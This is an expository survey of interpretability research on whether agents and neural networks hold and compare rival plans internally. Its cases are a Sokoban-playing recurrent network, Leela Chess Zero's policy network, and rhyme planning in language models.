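So far the agent has had two or three options, but people often have thousands. A student deciding how to get food could walk to hundreds of restaurants, grow her own food or steal some from a communal refrigerator, but she will consider almost none of these options. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018) propose in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning* that people use cached values to select a few options, then evaluate only those few based on the current situation.

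In their model, the chance of drawing an option is a softmax of its cached value. Suppose the junction has a third route, C, and the cached values are 5 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the probabilities of being drawn first are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. If the agent draws two routes without replacement, C is among them about 20% of the time. So if C now leads to a reward of 8, the agent fails to consider it in about four decisions out of five, however carefully it evaluates A and B.

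Phillips and colleagues simulated 10,000 such agents, each choosing among 1,000 options after evaluating only 10. This worked poorly when the options' past and current values were unrelated. When the two had a correlation of 0.75, the agents earned almost twice as much as agents that chose by past value alone, and nearly as much as agents that evaluated every option.

In a later experiment, human participants learned point values for 14 ordinary words, half worth 0 to 2 points and half worth 8 to 10. They then answered eight timed questions, such as which of the words has the most vertical lines in its letters. The points were irrelevant to these questions, and participants were told so. The analysis included the 205 of 300 people who met its criteria. They mostly chose words that suited the question, but they also chose formerly valuable words more often than chance (p = .01).

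This pattern could also arise if people answered some questions by old value and others by counting lines, or if they added the two kinds of value together. Phillips and colleagues compared models of these possibilities, and the model in which people first select a small set fitted best by a wide margin. They also restricted the models to words that each person could still recall, so forgotten words can't be the whole explanation. Old value contributed only 17% of the weight in selecting words for consideration on average, and less than 10% for about half the participants. The rest of the weight went to the word's value for the current question, which people could probably guess roughly from cues such as its length. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people consider a small set than that they use old value to select it.

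People can also see the words they leave out as unavailable. Participants tended to treat low-value words as ones they couldn't have chosen when they judged quickly, but not when they took time to consider.

An AI agent can use the same division of labour. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the policy samples four candidate actions at each step. The system tries each distinct candidate for one step in a copy of the environment, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value of the resulting state. The success rate was 70.4% when the agent took the action with the best result, 56.9% when it took a majority vote among the four, and 54.4% when it used a single sample. A control that used the trial step only to spot actions that immediately finished the task reached 59.5%, so most of the gain came from comparing intermediate states.

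The policy was the same throughout, so its own preferences did not reflect differences between the actions that the critic could detect after one step. The larger system makes the comparison, which covers at most four actions. An action that the policy does not sample is not evaluated, even if the policy gives it some probability.

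## Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The Sokoban network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in *An investigation of model-free planning* behaves like a planner, but unlike a tree search, it has no hand-written code for comparing moves. Researchers have since looked inside networks with the same design and can describe in some detail how they choose a route.

### The game and the network

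In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

This makes the game a good test of planning. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can block the only way to another box and make the level unsolvable, even though the damage may not show until many moves later. A player who always takes the move that looks best now will lose many levels that a player who looks ahead would solve.

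The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. The three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. A layer computes the new numbers for a square mostly from the old numbers for that square and its neighbours, so information spreads across the board step by step. The state also carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue earlier computation.

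Training adjusts the network to earn more reward as it plays levels, without directly rewarding it for planning. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

### Reading the plan square by square

Thomas Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the network really plans or only follows complicated rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read two properties of each square from the hidden state:

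- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it, the correct label is "right" until the first push and "down" after that.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is calculated for each of the five labels from false alarms and misses, then averaged. Their smallest probes took as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. As a baseline, they trained probes on the board itself.

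The probes on the hidden state did far better than the baseline in all three layers. Giving them the surrounding 3 × 3 block of squares barely helped, although it helped the baseline a lot. This suggests that the network has already computed what will happen at a square and stores the result at that square's position in the hidden state. With similar probes on harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues reached F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. Their box probe predicted over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

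The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected lines from boxes to targets, though an arrow is occasionally missing or wrong. Bush and colleagues call these arrows the agent's internal plan.

However, the labels come from what the agent went on to do. If the hidden state also held a route that the agent later dropped, a probe that reported this route would be marked wrong. The probe also gives only one answer per square, so it can't show that the agent is considering pushing a box either down or to the right from the same square.

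### How the plan grows

The arrows change from tick to tick. Bush and colleagues saw lines of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, which resembles an algorithm called bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can cover fewer squares. If a target is 8 steps from a box on an open grid, searching 8 steps out from the box covers 145 squares, while searching 4 steps from each end covers 41 around the box and 41 around the target.

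The network also extends several lines in the same tick because it applies the same calculation to every square at once. Bush and colleagues therefore describe its method as parallelised bidirectional search.

One of their levels has a corridor 14 squares long, with a box and a target at the far end. Another target lies on the corridor's entrance square, with a box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks:

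1. After three ticks, when the agent would normally move, the plan is to push the nearby box onto the entrance target. This would earn a reward immediately but block the corridor.
2. Over the next ticks, the planned path to the far box grows backward from that box towards the entrance.
3. The path reaches the entrance square, so the agent now has to walk through the square where it was going to leave the nearby box.
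4. The plan changes. The agent will now push the nearby box out of the way and enter the corridor.

In the five such levels that they illustrate, the agent failed when it had to move at once and succeeded after waiting.

If the path has to grow along the corridor, the agent should need more time when the corridor is longer. Bush and colleagues tested this with 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels of each length, the agent needed no waiting steps for length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the extra time to extend a plan, since a general benefit from more computation wouldn't obviously depend on corridor length.

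### Time to think

These forced pauses, which researchers call thinking steps, also help on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

The macro F1 score of the decoded plan also rises during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues compared versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training and found that the network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the same time as the decodable plan appeared.

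The network sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these loops probably give it more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during the loops, versus 0.60 at comparable times outside them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, these networks replaced many of the loops with standing still.

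But none of this shows that the network considers more than one plan. A program that slowly builds a single route and repairs it when it doesn't work would also benefit from more time.

### Editing the plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. In 200 levels the agent chose where to walk, and in another 200 it chose where to push a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

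A trained probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$. To make the network represent answer $k$ at the square $(x,y)$, the researchers added these weights to the numbers $g_{x,y}$ that one layer holds for that square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers wrote "never" onto squares along the short route, and an arrow onto the square where the long route begins. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, but stopped writing the arrow once the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random weights of similar size.

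| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often and their results varied widely, so disturbing the network may be enough to divert it in some levels. The trained edits worked much better, especially in the last layer. After the edits, the decoded arrows also followed the long route, including through squares the researchers had not edited.

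The plan therefore does guide the agent. But the edits erase the short route and supply the start of the long one, so the network might build the rest of the long route only after the edit. The edits' success doesn't show that the network had already represented the long route, or that it would have compared the two routes.

### One plan or several

Pushing a box down and pushing it right are two options, and each can begin a different route to a target. The network might represent both routes at once and select one, or it might represent one route, extend it, and replace it if it fails. The decoded arrows could look much the same in both cases.

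The parallel search that Bush and colleagues illustrate doesn't settle whether the network represents alternative options, because the lines growing at the same time usually belong to different boxes or targets and are parts of one plan for the whole level. In another of their examples, two such parts conflict. For the first three ticks, the network plans to push two boxes onto the same target. One of the boxes can't go anywhere else, and the network reroutes the other over the next two ticks.

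The examples of rejected routes show one route after another. In one level, the plan first pushes a box down a corridor, which would trap the agent on the wrong side of the box. A few ticks later, the plan takes the box a longer way round. The network may have compared two routes, or it may have repaired a single plan.

When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route during a level, the network found another route in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished. The two failures to switch give a little more support to the repair account, since a network that kept comparing all the available routes should have switched every time. But walls never disappeared during training, so these failures may be weak evidence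 about ordinary play.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned towards the view that the network forms a single plan. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. They found no simultaneous plans for the same choice and no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan. The number of thinking steps a level required also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

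### Two routes for one box

Part of the difficulty was that the probe has to give a single answer for each square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state more directly. They treated each of the 32 numbers in each layer as a separate map of the whole board, called a channel. Of the 96 channels, 59 held parts of the plan. One, for example, has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box down. Because each direction has its own channels, a square can be marked "down" and "right" at the same time.

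When the researchers cleared what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced the rate by only 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the weights that connect the channels. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and weaken it. If the route leads to a dead end, this lets the network switch to another direction at the last fork. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive in one level, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

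The researchers also built a level where one box has two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes are visible by the second tick, with similar strength at the box's square, and both keep growing from each end. Four ticks later, "down" dominates at the box's square and the route that starts with "right" fades.

The network decides between them because the channels for different directions suppress each other. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and each direction's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength minus half the other's. The strengths become 0.53 and 0.49, then 0.55 and 0.47, and after five rounds they are 0.83 and 0.19. The real weights are more complicated, but they magnify a small lead in much the same way. In this level, the lead comes from a slight bias in the weights towards "down".

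When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, which shows that these connections normally eliminate one of them. This is also the best evidence that the network can hold rival routes for the same box, and it revises the group's 2024 conclusion.

### What the competition measures

To test whether the shorter route wins because the network compares lengths, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route. With three missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

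Competition between routes favours whichever connects sooner or more strongly. This is usually the shorter one, because routes grow at a limited speed. The network therefore tends to choose short routes without storing a number for the length of each.

In the level used in this experiment, at least, the network seems to meet all four conditions for having options. The two routes are distinct, each leads to the target, and their strengths compete. Moving one route a single square further from completion changed which route the network took, so the choice depended on the competition.

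Directions compete at a single square, and nothing in the network compares whole plans, but most search programs don't compare whole plans either. AlphaZero, for example, chooses between first moves by their visit counts, which reflect what the search found further on. The strengths at the box's square are similar, since contact with a distant target or wall changes them, but they are cruder because they leave out the penalty for each step.

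Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. This is more debatable, because the preference for short routes exists only in how fast routes grow, and the network doesn't represent it as an objective. The attraction of boxes to targets is a better candidate for a represented objective.

It is also unclear how often rival routes coexist in ordinary levels. The clearest cases come from levels built to produce them, and the routes may still be incomplete when the network settles on one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks with the same design, trained on the same game from different random starts, though the mutual suppression was clear in most of them, not all.

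*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists claims about planning in such agents that closely match those of Bush and colleagues. One is that "multiple partial plans can be extended in parallel", and another is that the agent revises a route that is infeasible or inferior. Both claims could be true of an agent that never represents two routes for the same box at once, so testing for rival routes would require a separate claim.

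Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how even the network they studied most closely decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network selects, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better.

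## Rival moves inside a network that plays chess

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, normally uses a tree search guided by a neural network. Researchers can switch off the search and use only the policy network, which computes move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers and receives no later positions as input. The policy network alone reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. If it compares moves by what would follow from them, it must do so within that single pass.

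The layout of Leela's hidden state makes this possible to study. The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in each layer move information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

### Looking ahead along one line

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether information about later moves affects the network's choice of a first move. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In its main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

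They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it could not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing one piece, so that Leela's preference changed a lot and the weaker network's changed little. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original board but replacing the numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board.

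At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the squares they expected to matter and, in each puzzle, picked the one of the other 61 that lowered the log odds most when patched. The average drop for that square was 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

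They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head has a table of 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

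Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the "rook heads" from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to use information about what the piece would do after it lands. A probe that starts from the first move's square also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

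This is strong evidence that Leela links later moves to the move it plays. The evidence doesn't cover the moves Leela rejects, because every puzzle has a single best line and Leela plays it. A network that worked out the consequences of one promising move and scored the rest by rules of thumb could produce all of these results. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

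### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines of play and then to rival lines. According to the abstract, the network can process information about positions "up to seven moves ahead". With each player's turn counted separately, the seventh move is the fourth by the player who moves first.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. On one set of seven-move puzzles, a probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights, and patching that square had a small effect. According to Cruz, the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can do.

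Even the fifth move matters only in some positions. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect when each of the opponent's replies landed where the player had just moved, as in a series of sacrifices. It had almost no effect when the fifth move landed where the opponent had just moved. The head L12H12 depends similarly on the pattern of captures, whether the pattern comes at the start of the line or two moves later. This suggests that the network learned a mechanism for certain kinds of sequence and can reuse it later in the line, which is much narrower than a general ability to look seven moves ahead.

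A network could also follow one line for seven moves and have no information about where any other first move leads, so we can't infer the number of lines it represents from the length of one.

### Positions with two good moves

To test for rival lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela was torn between two first moves, A and B. The conditions were strict:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
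- After either one, it gives the expected reply at least 70%, and the same goes for the third move after that.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's official solution, which is three moves long and doesn't end in checkmate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. In the altered boards used for patching, both first moves had to remain legal but be less attractive.

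Patching the square of first move B consistently raised the odds of A, and patching A's square raised the odds of B. This is expected, because the network computes a move's score partly from the square where it lands. More interestingly, patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of first move A, and patching the square of A's third move often raised the odds of first move B. So information tied to a later move in one line affects whether the network starts the other line.

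Cruz reports these effects as curves, without summary numbers, and notes that the effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. The curves cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effect of the rival line is strongest in the groups where L12H12 matters most.

A's probability can rise even if the patch changes nothing about A. Suppose A and B are the only moves and each has a score of 2, so softmax gives each 50%. If patching B's third square lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73% because the two must add up to 100%. The result therefore fits a network that scores each line separately and compares the scores only at the output. Cruz's study of L12H12 also fits such a network, because the head carried information from the third square to the first within each line but not noticeably between lines.

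Scoring moves separately would still count as comparing options, as it does for the look-ahead program. On this reading, Leela would meet all four conditions for having options, and the comparison would happen at the output.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that reading. The curves are averages over many puzzles, so they would look similar if Leela followed only line A in some positions and only line B in others. Showing that it holds both at once would require finding both effects in the same position. The square of B's third move might also matter because it belongs to a familiar pattern that makes B look good, even if the network doesn't represent a later move there. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. I think this is moderate evidence that Leela has information about where two rival moves lead, and weaker evidence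 that it has both at the same time.

Cruz found one case where the lines seem to mix. In handcrafted positions with two ways to force mate, L12H12 also linked the third square of one line to the first square of the other. But there were only a few such positions, none of the Lichess puzzles had two such mates, and Leela sometimes played neither mate.

### Reading a move from every layer

In the experiments so far, researchers changed one square at a time and observed the final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, instead asked which move the network would play if it stopped early. To read layer 7, they ran the network normally up to that layer and replaced with zero everything that later layers would add. They kept the steps that rescale the numbers, then passed the result to the part of the network that normally produces the move probabilities.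 This method is called the logit lens.

One of their puzzles turns on a bishop sacrifice. Black gives check by moving the bishop to h2, the king takes it, and a black rook then wins material on c6. The readings for the three main candidates are:

| Layer | Bishop to h2 | Rook takes on e3 | Rook to e5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 86.8% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 14.6% | 43.6% | 31.6% |
| 7 | 16.5% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
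| 8 | 23.4% | 50.5% | 21.7% |
| 11 | 23.2% | 31.8% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 51.2% | 5.7% | 35.9% |
| 13 | 67.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Output | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The distribution at layer 7 exists only because the researchers stopped the computation there and applied the last step to the result, and nothing in the network uses it. So the shift from an easy capture to a quieter rook move and finally to the sacrifice doesn't by itself show that the network compares these moves, even though the two rook moves swap the lead at every layer from 7 to 11.

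That last step returns probabilities that add up to 100% for any input. When it is applied to this position before the first layer, it gives 57.5% to a pawn move that gets 1.1% in the final output. A high probability for a move therefore isn't enough to show that the network is considering it.

The readings contain information about chess. When Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play each other, always choosing the top move, the Elo rating rose from 351 for the input to 1,028 for layer 7, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. An arbitrary decoding would be unlikely to produce such a steady improvement. The method also has no trained parts, whereas some other decoders are trained to reproduce the final output from earlier layers, which would tend to hide any disagreement between those layers and the output.

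Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the ranking of moves at the middle layers had little in common with the final ranking, and agreement rose sharply only from about layer 12. The spread of the probabilities stayed roughly constant. If the network were gradually eliminating moves from a stable set of candidates, the spread should narrow. The pattern looks more like repeated reordering, although the network may be reordering options or just computing a series of half-finished scores.

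The readings also don't measure what the network knows about a move's consequences. The 49% for rook to e5 might come from some knowledge of where the move leads, or from a general preference for active rooks. A low reading doesn't show that the network lacks a continuation for a move, either. In the position with the knight sacrifice on g6, the reading gives the winning move only 16% at layer 10, but in Jenner and colleagues' experiments, patching the third move's square at around that layer seriously impairs the network's performance.

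The layer-by-layer readings are good for finding candidate rival moves, but by themselves they are weak evidence that the network compares those moves. A stronger test would be to take a move that leads at layer 7, patch the squares of its continuation, and see whether its lead shrinks.

The probabilities at intermediate layers do show a difference between moves that is missing from the final output. Rook to e5 was the most probable move halfway through the network and finishes at 0.17%, while rook to h6 never got above 1.3% at any layer and finishes at 0.15%.

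### Correct moves that the network drops

In many puzzles, the right move ranks first at some layer but no longer does at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They found the same pattern in Leela networks of other sizes.

In one puzzle, the correct move is the top choice at layer 12 but not at the output. The solution is a mate in two that starts with a queen sacrifice on f1. The sacrifice's probability falls from 88% at layer 12 to 31% at layer 13 and 6% at the output, where a losing queen retreat leads with 37%.

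Some of these early successes could be luck. There are 16 readings, one before the first layer and one after each of the 15 layers, so the right move has many chances to rank first. Early layers also favor captures and checks, and more than three quarters of the correct moves in the forgotten set are captures, while a similar share give check. The queen sacrifice already had 46% after the first layer, presumably because that layer favors captures and not because the network had calculated a mate.

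Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the network used look-ahead there too. Patching the square of the correct line's third move again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in the queen sacrifice it lowered the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

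This may be the most useful result on alternatives in the chess studies. The network contains information about what would follow from the sacrifice, even though it doesn't play that move. The information raises the sacrifice's probability, but not enough for the network to play it. Jenner and colleagues could show that the network had such information only for moves that it did play.

The final layers seem to tip the balance towards safety. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure the shift, Sandmann and colleagues took scores for features such as king safety from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

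$$\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer's reading gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move improves the feature. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then added a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state at layer 13, chosen to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

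Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safe play override solutions that look-ahead has found. The steering result supports a role for safety, but it doesn't cleanly separate this override from other effects. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover answers the network already had. Puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so almost any push towards aggressive play might help.

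The network probably learned its preference for safety from more typical positions, where it is usually sensible. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training could instead have taught the network to avoid these moves because search tends to reject them. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move.

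The network's estimate of who is winning also favours the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But the researchers obtained this figure by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. This shows that the network can evaluate the position after a move when given it, but not that it had done so when it chose its move.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still led after the last attention step and lost its lead only in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. A researcher who took the leading move at layer 12 or 13 as the network's final choice would often be wrong.

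These experiments trace the line that follows from the correct move. They don't test whether the network has similar information about the quiet move it plays instead. The network may compare the continuations of both moves, or it may weigh a calculated continuation of the correct move against a general preference for safe moves. In the second case, it would represent the consequences of only one of the two moves.

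## Several continuations in a language model's hidden state

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme with the first. A language model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and find a suitable word at the end, or it could choose the last word early and write a line that leads up to it. Before the model starts the line, its hidden state might represent one possible last word, several, or only the sound that the last word has to match.

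In 2025, researchers studied the hidden state of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote couplets. They broke the state down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

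According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended on other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting a feature for "green" could make the model end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a word worked about 70% of the time.

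This study gives the best evidence among the rhyme studies that a model represents several candidates at once, because the features for two different words were active together. It shows less clearly that the model compared them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model might have used the "habit" feature that was already active, or it might have looked for a rhyme again and found "habit". Strengthening "habit" slightly and checking whether "rabbit" weakens would test competition more directly. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

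### Steering the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a simpler test that others could repeat, so they used 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had 105 first lines of couplets for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". For each of 20 pairs of families, they averaged a model's hidden state at the end of each family's first lines and subtracted one average from the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the hidden state at a single token while the model wrote a couplet.

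Steering usually made the model rhyme with the second family instead of the first. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering, and only the models weakest at rhyming did much worse.

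To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the last word. If a model had already planned the rhyme when it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the words before "trick" should make a word in "-ick" more likely even without the first line. All the models did better than chance, and lines written under steering led to the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

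However, in most of the models steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. The hidden state there represents a word the model has just read, so changing it may only change which word the model later uses to choose a rhyme. Steering can therefore change the rhyme even if the model hadn't yet planned one.

The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved any information about the rhyme there from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In four couplets from Gemma2 9B, replacing the outputs of two attention heads with their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next word.

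### Readable at the line break, but mostly unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the rhyme at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted this word clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

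To test whether the models use this information, they applied activation patching, the method Jenner and colleagues used on chess positions. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fear" and on the same line ending in "fright", then copied the hidden state at the line break from the first run into the second. If the model relies on the information in that state, the line it writes next should rhyme with "fear".

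In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, depending on the layer. The same patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the rhyme could be read from the hidden state there. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in all three models. So Qwen and Llama seem to go back to that word when they produce the rhyme, even though its sound can also be read at the line break.

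Ma and Rui also found the layer at which the change happens in Gemma. Up to about layer 30, patching the rhyme word redirects the couplet. After that, patching the rhyme word has much less effect and patching the line break has more. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only what these heads copied from the rhyme word, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the line break. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from five pairs of first lines, but Ma and Rui saw the same shift when they repeated the experiment with steering. The agreement with Maar and colleagues on Gemma3 27B also makes it unlikely that the result is an artefact of one method.

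Both studies steered or patched towards one rhyme at a time, so neither tested for rival plans. A model can also represent a rhyme family without representing a list of candidate words. A hidden state that contains only the sound "-ight" is compatible with "light", "night" and "sight", but the model need not have represented any of them.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read much longer continuations. They took the hidden state of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break, copied it into an otherwise blank prompt, and let the model write. The generated text resembled the original next paragraph about as closely as text the model wrote after seeing only that paragraph's first five tokens. A second method, which translates the hidden state into a summary of the coming text, did slightly better.

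This suggests that the hidden state contains rough information about the next paragraph before the model writes it. But the comparison uses a single continuation, so if the model represented two possible topics, only one of them would be counted. Sampling several continuations and finding different topics wouldn't show that the model had represented them all, because a vague hidden state could also produce varied text.

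### Whether the earlier words make room for the last one

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word from a hidden state is not enough to show planning. A probe could easily predict several future tokens of a model that is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody needs a plan to do that. They set two conditions:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word.
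- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make room for it.

A model can represent a later word without planning backward from it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" in any case, so it didn't choose "is" in order to reach "Austin".

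The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common. The smallest wrote "a" every time, while the largest also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

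The researchers found features for the planned word in these models and tested whether those features affected the choice of article. Setting the features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying the features by five in cases they had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail without this change. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

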